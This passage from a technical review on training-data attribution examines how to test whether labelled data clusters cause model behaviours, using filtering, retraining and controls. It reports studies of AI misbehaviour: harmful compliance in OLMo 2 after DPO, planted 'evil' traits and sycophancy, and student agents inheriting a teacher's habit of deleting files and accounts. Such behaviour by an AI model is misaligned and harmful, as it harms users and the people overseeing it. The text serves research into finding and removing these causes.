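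People also have difficulty predicting which part of an image activates a unit, and seeing example images helps only a little. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) covered different parts of the same photograph and asked participants which version would activate a unit more. Participants were right about 67% of the time after seeing example images and 60% of the time without any. Always choosing the version that hid less of the main object was right 63% of the time.

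These experiments show that people can recognize a unit's strongest examples while understanding little about what activates it, which makes it easy to maintain a confident but wrong interpretation. They don't measure confirmation bias, because none of them gave participants a hypothesis to defend.

*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) is about saliency maps, which highlight the words that most affected a model's answer. The researchers admit that they considered a map good when it highlighted the words they would have chosen themselves. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) argues that people's expectations can distort comparisons between explanation methods, because people find it easier to predict a model that behaves as they expect.

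In *HIVE* (2021), people who saw an explanation tended to believe an image classifier's prediction even when it was wrong, although they were more confident about correct predictions. The paper calls this confirmation bias, but the participants may have just found the explanations persuasive. Some misreadings don't come from prior beliefs, so hiding the hypothesis from readers wouldn't prevent them. For example, *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) found that a word's length affected how important people thought it was, even though the explanation showed its importance directly.

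### Shared habits of explainers and scorers

A language model that scores labels sees the label before it judges the texts, like the expert who read the descriptions first. But its answers can be checked against the feature's activity. A scorer that reads the label too broadly will accept some inactive texts and lose points. The penalty is very small when the inactive texts are random, so this check depends on close negatives. Knowing the expected result can also distort a model's descriptions, as Murray and colleagues found with the judge that could see their failure criteria.

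Labeling errors are harder to detect when the explainer and scorer share an association. Suppose an explainer wrongly labels a group of company names "authority". If the scorer also associates company names with authority, it will identify the active texts correctly and the label will score highly, even though a person who read only the label would expect different texts. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their scorer, which was also one of their explainers, might favor its own labels, but argue that classifying texts leaves less room for this than rating labels would. A shared association could still affect the classification.

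Agreement between several explainers is strong evidence only if they make different mistakes. If three explainers each mislabel 20% of features independently, all three are wrong on 0.8% of features. But if 10% of features mislead all three in the same way, they agree on a wrong label for at least 10%.

An analyst can test for favoritism by having two models, A and B, label the same features and score both sets of labels. Let $S_{AB}$ be the average score of A's labels when B is the scorer. The average advantage of scoring one's own labels is

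$$F=\frac{(S_{AA}-S_{AB})+(S_{BB}-S_{BA})}{2}$$

If A's labels score 0.86 with A and 0.80 with B, and B's labels score 0.84 with B and 0.78 with A, then $F$ is 0.06. A generally better explainer or a generally more lenient scorer doesn't change $F$, because these effects cancel out. The test requires four rounds of scoring instead of one. It also misses associations that both models share, so people would have to check a sample of labels to find them.

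### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is blinding. A reader receives the label and a shuffled set of active and inactive texts, including some that nearly fit, and marks those that fit without knowing which are active. The reader can still be too generous, but no longer favors the active texts. Blinding needs a second person, because whoever found the cluster has already seen its examples. Kim and colleagues hid the experts' judgments from the author who prepared the reference labels, which took about eight hours for 233 features.

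To measure how easily readers find meaning in unrelated clusters, which blinding doesn't show, an analyst can mix the suspected cluster with nine decoys and ask readers which of the ten best explains the behavior. If five readers guess at random, the chance that at least three choose the suspected cluster is below 1%. But random decoys make the test too easy if the analyst chose the suspected cluster because it looked relevant. The analyst can make better decoys by repeating the search with shuffled influence scores and again choosing clusters that look relevant. Even then, the readers' choice shows only which cluster seems most relevant. Reading ten clusters also takes about ten times as long as reading one.

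Kim and colleagues recommend that labeling tools require readers to see the examples before the label. This adds little time. The two experts in their study who worked in this order spent 0.79 and 0.93 minutes per feature when judging labels, compared with 0.75 for the third. Readers sometimes find no pattern on their own. When this happened to one of the two, the expert turned to the models' description, "careful examination of records", but still rejected the labels after rereading the texts, so seeing a label doesn't always prevent a critical reading.

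Several independent readers can correct one another, but the evidence for this is limited. When Kim and colleagues combined their three experts' judgments, macro-F1 against the reference labels rose from about 0.4 to 0.62. Most of the gain came from replacing a classifier's guesses with human judgments. Majority voting applied to only 33 features and produced a net gain of nine correct labels. The three experts each worked for three hours at $70 an hour, which cost $630 in total. Readers lose their independence if they discuss the features first or have all seen the same label.

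An analyst can also write down rival labels before the test. Klayman and Ha describe a version of Wason's task in which the experimenters called sets that followed the rule "DAX" and all other sets "MED". Participants treated these as two rules, looked for examples of each, and were much more successful. Similarly, a developer who had written down both "praise for the user" and "praise for creative writing" would have had a reason to try praise for a business plan. This works only if someone thinks of the right rival, so it helps to ask a colleague who doesn't share the original suspicion.

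## Testing a concept explanation by changing the data and retraining

Blinded readers and rival labels can show whether a label fits a cluster, but a retraining test is needed to show whether the cluster affected the model.

The simplest test is to remove the cluster and retrain the model. The result should at least be compared with removing the same amount of data at random, because removing almost any data can weaken a behavior. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee (2026) trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations, and 18.7% of its answers to test questions were misaligned. When they removed a random half of the mixture, the rate fell to 13.9%, although risky advice still made up half of the remaining data. A developer who saw the same drop after removing a cluster of that size would have learned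 nothing about the cluster.

The useful quantity is therefore

$$E=B(D_{\text{random}})-B(D_{\text{cluster}})$$

where $B$ is again how often the behavior occurs after training. The dataset $D_{\text{cluster}}$ lacks the cluster, and $D_{\text{random}}$ lacks the same number of random examples, preferably of about the same total length. Several random sets are better than one, since a single set may happen to contain unusual examples.

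If $E$ is clearly above zero, some property of the cluster other than its size matters. A developer needs to know at least this much, but can't tell from $E$ alone which property is responsible.

### Planted misalignment

Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence, their method for scoring how much each example strengthens a concept, on four datasets in which half the answers were known to be bad: extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code, or math solutions with mistakes. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each dataset and ranked the examples by their influence on an "evil" direction. Then they removed the highest-ranked examples, retrained the model, and had a language model rate how evil its answers were.

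Removing the top-ranked examples substantially lowered the rating in every setting, and training on only those examples raised it. For the insecure code, training on the full dataset gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, and training on the selected subset gave a score about ten times as high. Concept Influence worked best for the evil trait in Qwen, but the projection difference, one of the scores that takes less compute, did better for sycophancy on the opinions and the medical advice.

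On the math mistakes, which have little in common with the test questions, the scores that take less compute became unreliable, and the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples. This is probably because the examples don't look evil. One solution, for example, doubles a number it should have halved. Such text would hardly activate a direction for evil, even if training on many of these examples makes a model more evil. An analyst looking for clusters that resemble the behavior could overlook this cause for the same reason.

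Kowal and colleagues also filtered by concept, grouping the opinion data by SAE feature and deleting whole groups, starting with the most influential, until they had removed a given share of the dataset. Filtering with Concept Influence again reduced the trait more than filtering with ordinary influence functions, with the largest gap when they removed between 25% and 80% of the data. Deletions of that size cover many features at once, so the experiment supports the ranking as a whole but doesn't test whether any single feature, such as the one labeled as slavery and race relations, contributed to the behavior.

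In their last experiment, Kowal and colleagues used OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which about 2 to 3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. When they trained only on the 5% of examples that the vector filter ranked safest, the model again scored 67 for following instructions, and its evil score was 0.8. This result is useful to a developer who wants a safer model, but it is weaker evidence about causes, because the amount of data changed along with its content, and they observed that safety generally declined as the amount of data grew. To control for this, the safest 5% should be compared with a random 5%.

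### A harmful habit in OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied a harmful behavior that nobody had planted, so unlike researchers working with planted data, they didn't know the cause in advance. After SFT, the open model OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests. After DPO, it complied with many of them if the user added an instruction about format. For example, the DPO model complied 95% of the time when asked for a message of no more than 50 words spreading false information about a competitor, but always refused when the request had no word limit.

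To find the responsible data, the researchers collected 150 prompts on which only the DPO model complied, and only when the prompt included the extra instruction. For each prompt, they subtracted the average activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer, then averaged these differences across prompts into a single probe. They computed the same kind of difference between the chosen and rejected answers in each of the 378,000 preference pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference aligned with the probe. They then edited the data, repeated DPO from the SFT model and tested the new model on 120 prompts written by real users.

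| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful answers | Remaining question |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% | Which property of these pairs mattered? |
| Swap the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% | Did the swap remove the cause, or teach the model to refuse? |
| Remove every pair with an answer from any of four source models | 84% | How much of the reduction came from removing so much data? |

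The 63% reduction is good evidence that the ranking found relevant data. The comparisons included random removal, and the probe also did better than a language-model judge and a gradient-based method when each removed 30,000 pairs. But the other two methods did better when the fewest pairs were removed.

Even this success doesn't show whether the better label is "toxic answers" or "toxic answers that follow formatting instructions". Xiao and Aranguri tried two versions of the judge. One ranked pairs by how much more toxic the chosen answer was, and the other also considered whether the answer followed the prompt's instructions. Filtering with either version had similar effects.

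The swap seems more specific, because it keeps every text and changes only which answer the training rewards. But the 30,000 swapped pairs also train the model to refuse, which could reduce harmful answers even if the original pairs had not caused them.

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how strongly rewritten examples can teach a model new behavior. They selected the 2.5% of SFT examples whose influence scores predicted the most support for refusing harmful requests. On a safety test where higher scores are safer, the original model scored 0.84. It scored 0.83 after they removed these examples and 0.81 after they removed random ones, so the removal had no clear effect. When they instead rewrote the answers so that the model complied, the score fell to 0.42, compared with 0.63 when they rewrote random examples this way. The difference suggests that the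 influence scores helped identify examples where a change matters more. However, the large effect of rewriting random examples shows that a model can learn a new behavior from data that had little to do with the old one.

The 84% reduction comes from a larger change. Twenty language models had written the answers. Xiao and Aranguri dropped every pair with an answer from any of the four models that contributed most to the top of the ranking. If all 20 models had contributed equally, this would remove about 37% of the pairs, compared with 8% for removing the 30,000 pairs. A fair control would drop four models at random. Each ranking method selected a different set of four, and the most effective set came from a variant of the probe, so choosing the best result after the fact raised the 84% figure.

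#### Clusters with opposite effects

Xiao and Aranguri also tried to find harmful behaviors without knowing what to look for. They compared test prompts with training pairs by the similarity of their difference vectors and clustered the results. Two of the clusters contained harmful requests that the SFT model had refused and the DPO model had answered. In one cluster's training pairs, the chosen answer complied and the rejected answer refused, but in the other's, the chosen answer refused, so those pairs should have taught the model to refuse.

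An automatic labeler that read only the prompts would probably call both clusters "harmful requests". A developer who deleted everything under that label would remove the pairs that teach refusal along with those that teach compliance. The two effects could cancel out, and the developer would wrongly conclude that harmful requests in the data had no effect.

Xiao and Aranguri don't claim that clustering alone would have revealed the behavior. They had already noticed it in user prompts with this unusual format, and the clusters mixed such prompts with other harmful requests.

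### Six behaviors that filtering barely changed

Rosser and Lee examined seven behaviors that appeared after SFT of OLMo 3 7B. The model used bold text, presented both sides of an issue, cited ethical frameworks, leaned liberal, was friendly toward the Chinese government, told users their feelings were valid, and refused harmful requests. To save money, they trained a small set of added parameters on about 25,000 documents, 1% of the SFT data. They ranked the documents with probes, a language-model judge, changes in activations, and influence functions, then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained.

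Filtering clearly affected only one of the seven behaviors, refusals. For the other six, removing the top 10% of documents generally did no better than removing random ones. Filtering with one probe seemed to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but that training run had failed to turn the model into an assistant, and the model scored like the untuned model on all the other behaviors too.

The result for "your feelings are valid" is especially surprising because only about 50 documents (0.2%) contained words like these together. Removing 2,500 documents should have been more than enough, but the judge was instructed to ignore the topic and look for indirect signs such as deference to the user, so its top 10% may not have included all 50. Deleting those 50 directly would have tested the obvious explanation better.

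To test whether bold text in the training documents explained the model's use of bold, researchers removed the bold markers from every document and retrained the model. The retrained model used bold in as many answers as before.

Rosser and Lee also trained models on only coding problems, or only reasoning and science problems. Most of the behaviors still appeared, though bold text and validating feelings were less prominent, but refusals did not increase. When they added the 25% of documents ranked highest for refusal to the coding data, the model began to refuse. Two tests therefore support the link between these documents and refusals, which became rarer when the documents were missing and appeared when they were added to other data.

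#### The same methods on planted data

The failures might mean only that the attribution methods were bad. Rosser and Lee checked this on the mixture of financial advice and harmless conversations, using each method to remove 6,000 of the 12,000 documents.

| Method | Share of the risky advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining | Improvement over random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% | |
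| Influence functions | 70.8% | 12.2% | 1.8 points |
| Changes in activations | 67.6% | 6.1% | 7.8 points |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% | 11.3 points |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0% | 13.9 points |

Three of the four methods clearly worked. The small improvement from influence functions could be chance, since the test used 800 answers per model and the standard error of a difference is about 1.7 points. Finding more of the bad documents doesn't always help more. Influence functions removed a larger share than the activation method, but left twice as many misaligned answers.

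#### Two explanations

Rosser and Lee suggest that the model may learn the six behaviors during SFT from weak signals spread over nearly all the documents. Alternatively, it may have learned them before SFT, as part of a general assistant character that almost any SFT data can bring out.

They think the second explanation is more likely for OLMo 3. Between pretraining and SFT, the model went through "mid-training" on 100 billion tokens, which included instruction data related to the later SFT data. When they made the mid-trained model begin its reasoning with "Okay,", it behaved more like the SFT model. The difference disappeared for some behaviors but remained substantial for bold text, validating feelings and refusals. When they started from a model without mid-training, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings. This fits the second explanation but doesn't rule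 out the first.

The result may not extend to a full training run, which might teach some behaviors that their small run only brought out. Only 49% of their model's answers passed a basic test of whether it was acting as an assistant, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3. The study also covers only SFT. In DPO, Bhalla and colleagues filtered tokens and returned the use of bold and other formatting to about its level before DPO. This is consistent with the failure to remove bold during SFT, because undoing what DPO added still leaves whatever the model had learned earlier.

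### Planted and natural behaviors

Planted behaviors are easier to remove because researchers usually put the cause in a large share of the data, such as half of it in both sets of misalignment experiments. They also choose a behavior that the original model rarely shows, and the planted examples often differ from the rest in obvious ways. A method that finds these examples has passed a basic check, but may still fail on a behavior with many weak causes.

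The way researchers plant a behavior can also affect how easily it is detected. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, then tried to detect the habit from the models' activations. Success varied widely with the training method. Habits worked into the original DPO data, the most realistic method, were often among the hardest to detect. These results are a reason to distrust conclusions from a single planted example, although the study didn't test whether filtering could remove the habits.

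Filtering sometimes does change natural behaviors. The two clear successes, harmful compliance in OLMo 2 and refusals in OLMo 3, both concern how a model responds to harmful requests. Post-training data contain explicit examples of such responses, and a model can't easily learn them from coding problems. These conditions aren't sufficient, because Luo and colleagues failed to change refusals by removing data. However, they deleted only 2.5% of the data, compared with 8% in the OLMo 2 experiment and at least 10% in the OLMo 3 experiment.

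### Why removal supports the ranking but not the label

Suppose a developer deletes 2,000 examples labeled "flattering the user", and the retrained model flatters less than one trained after random removal. This doesn't prove that the label names the cause, because the developer would have deleted the same texts and measured the same drop if the label had been "exclamation marks" or "answers from supplier 7".

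Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce one kind of formatting at a time. They used a linear probe for a single feature, such as bold text, to decide which parts of the DPO data to filter. After retraining, the model also used fewer emojis, tables, dashes and horizontal lines. They concluded that the probe was acting as a general "style probe". The filtering worked, but "bold text" was the wrong description of what it removed. Filters based on SAE features had fewer side effects, though they also reduced formatting less overall.

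Testing a label requires data that fits that label but not its rivals, or the reverse. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) sorted pretraining documents by 24 topics and 24 formats, which lets researchers examine one while holding the other fixed. They then made a model forget documents with high influence scores and, as a comparison, random documents on the same topic. For literature, forgetting the high-scoring documents hurt social reasoning more than forgetting the random ones, so the scores carry information beyond the topic. A developer can use the same kind of comparison to test whether a concept matters beyond its style.

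### A proposed test with five arms

None of the three filtering studies ran a complete test of this kind. The following design is a proposal based on their results and has not itself been tested.

Suppose a model flatters users on 40% of test prompts, and attribution points to a cluster of 2,000 SFT examples labeled "flattering the user". Most of the answers in these examples are also exuberant and full of exclamation marks. The developer retrains the model on five altered datasets, called arms.

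1. **The cluster.** Remove the 2,000 examples.
2. **Random data.** Remove 2,000 random examples.
3. **The same style without the concept.** Remove 2,000 exuberant answers that don't flatter anyone, like the birthday card and the chant in the invented dataset of twelve examples.
4. **The concept outside the cluster.** Remove 2,000 answers that flatter or endorse false claims in a flat style.
5. **The same content reworded.** Keep the cluster, but rewrite its answers in a flat style with the same praise.

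In the next table, "drop" means that flattery falls by clearly more than the loss of data alone would explain.

| Explanation | Cluster removed | Random data removed | Same style without flattery removed | Flattery outside the cluster removed | Cluster reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in the data causes the behavior | Drop | No drop | No drop | Drop | No drop |
| Exuberant style causes it | Drop | No drop | Drop | No drop | Drop |
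| Only flattery in an exuberant style causes it | Drop | No drop | No drop | No drop | Drop |
| Only one kind of flattery causes it, such as praise for poems, and it occurs only in the cluster | Drop | No drop | No drop | No drop | No drop |
| The cluster ranked first by chance | No drop | No drop | No drop | No drop | No drop |
| Flattery causes it, but there is plenty left after any one removal | No drop | No drop | No drop | No drop | No drop |
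| The model flattered users before SFT | No drop | No drop | No drop | No drop | No drop |

In a hypothetical example, flattery falls to 25% without the cluster, 39% without the random data, 27% without the other exuberant answers, 38% without the flatly worded flattery, and 26% after rewording. An ordinary removal test would compare only the first two figures and seem to confirm the label. Given the other three results, style is the better explanation.

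Real results will rarely be this clear, because style and flattery may both contribute. The developer should write down the predictions before training and compare the sizes of the drops, rather than count the arms that show one.

The arms also have to be comparable. If the flattery is weaker in the flat answers than in the cluster, removing the flat answers may have little effect even if flattery is the cause. To match the groups, the developer can have a blinded reader or language model rate the strength of flattery and style in all the examples. If the dataset has too few suitable examples for the third and fourth arms, the developer can write new ones and add them.

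*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) provides a precedent for that option. Dang, Xie and Younis trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts, then trained student models on the teacher's harmless outputs. As a control, they trained another teacher on the same tasks in the same format, but with reversible actions in place of deletions. Any difference between the two teachers' students therefore can't come from the format alone.

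Rewording needs its own control, because the new model may learn the habits of the model that rewrites the answers. The developer should have the same model reword 2,000 random examples and use the result as the baseline. Rewording also replaces the exact sequence of tokens, so a drop could mean that the cluster carried a hidden signal, as in subliminal learning, rather than that exuberance mattered. For DPO, the developer has to reword both answers in each pair, because rewording only the chosen one would create a new difference for the model to learn.

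Murray and colleagues' experiment with denied inventions comes close to part of this design because it changed the answers but kept the form of the questions.

### When removal seems to have no effect

Three of the explanations in the table predict no drop in any arm, so a developer who sees none can't yet clear the cluster.

A redundant cause is one for which the remaining data can substitute. As an invented illustration, suppose that training on $n$ flattering examples makes a model flatter users at the rate

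$$B(n)=40\%\times\frac{n}{n+200}$$

With 4,000 such examples, the rate is 38.1%. Removing a cluster of 1,000 lowers it to only 37.5%, which would be hard to distinguish from no effect. But adding the same 1,000 examples to a dataset with no flattery would raise the rate from 0 to 33.3%.

The developer can therefore test for redundancy by removing the cluster and the other flattering examples together, or by adding the cluster to data without flattery. Rosser and Lee's experiment with refusals and coding data tested the effect of adding examples. This kind of test shows that the examples can produce the behavior, but not that they were needed in the original run. Adding data can also fail to produce a behavior. *Watch the Weights* (2025) estimated that math made up about 5% of one OLMo model's SFT data and 8% of its DPO data, but the model solved only 8.5% of the problems in a test of grade-school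 math.

A diffuse cause is harder to test because there is no cluster to find. If each of 25,000 documents contributes equally, removing the top 10% of any ranking has the same effect as removing a random 10%. The behavior may then decline in proportion to the amount of data removed, regardless of which documents are removed first. Rosser and Lee saw something similar when they removed increasing amounts of data to reduce answers that present both sides. Removing documents by the judge's ranking never worked better than removing them at random, and the behavior declined similarly in both conditions. Training on unrelated slices of the data can support a diffuse cause, but the behavior would also appear in every slice if the model had learned it earlier.

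To separate these two possibilities, the developer needs to test the model from before the training stage. The baseline is easy to get wrong, because a model that can't yet hold a conversation will seem to lack most of an assistant's behaviors. Rosser and Lee's "Okay," is one way to bring it closer to an assistant before measuring. For DPO, the SFT model is already an assistant, and the developer can calculate what share of the increase a change in the data reversed:

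$$R=\frac{B_{\text{DPO}}-B_{\text{test}}}{B_{\text{DPO}}-B_{\text{SFT}}}$$

If flattery rises from 30% to 40% during DPO and a retrained model flatters 32% of the time, $R$ is 80%, although flattery fell by only a fifth. In tests of general sycophancy, Bhalla and colleagues found that the SFT model already scored high. Changing the DPO objective to penalize sycophancy brought the DPO model's score back to about the SFT model's level, and a much stronger penalty mainly damaged the model's other abilities.

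### Noise and cost

Two models trained on the same data can behave differently, because training starts from random values or processes the examples in a random order. Dang and colleagues trained three student models with the same setup, and the share of tasks on which a student chose a destructive action first ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%. Some of this variation came from the data, since their filter left between 64 and 245 examples depending on the run. Still, a developer who trained one model with a cluster and one without it could easily mistake such variation for an effect of the cluster.

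This problem is worst for small changes. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that noise often dominates the estimated influence of single examples. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) argues that attribution should predict the distribution of results across training runs, because data can change that distribution without changing the average. For instance, a cluster might make the models from a few runs much more sycophantic and the rest slightly less sycophantic.

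Developers can reduce the noise by giving the compared runs the same starting values and data order. When *LoRIF* (2026) removes a single example, it leaves that example's batch one short instead of moving later examples forward. Luo and colleagues also kept the order fixed. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs, $\rho$ is the correlation between paired runs, and $\delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting, each arm needs roughly

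$$n\approx\frac{15.7\,\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{\delta^2}$$

runs for an 80% chance of finding it at the 5% level. With a standard deviation of 4 percentage points and a difference of 4 points, that is about 16 runs per arm without pairing, or 8 if pairing gives a correlation of 0.5. The original dataset, the five arms and the control for rewording would then take 56 runs in total, and slightly more because the formula is optimistic for small samples.

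Few developers could afford to retrain a large model for this test. In the OLMo 2 study, ranking the data with a finished probe cost about $30, while Rosser and Lee found that retraining accounted for most of the time and cost of their project, even with 1% of the data. Smaller training runs are cheaper, but their results may not hold for the full model. Making a trained model forget selected data, as Matlin and colleagues did, avoids training from the beginning, but the resulting model isn't equivalent to one that never trained on that data. Outsiders also need the original data and the model from before the stage in question. Ai2 presents access to these as an advantage of fully open models such as OLMo.

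A developer can save money by running the arms in stages, starting with the cluster and random arms. If removing the cluster has a clear effect, the developer can then run the other three to test the label. If it doesn't, the money is better spent on adding the cluster to other data and on testing the model as it was before post-training.
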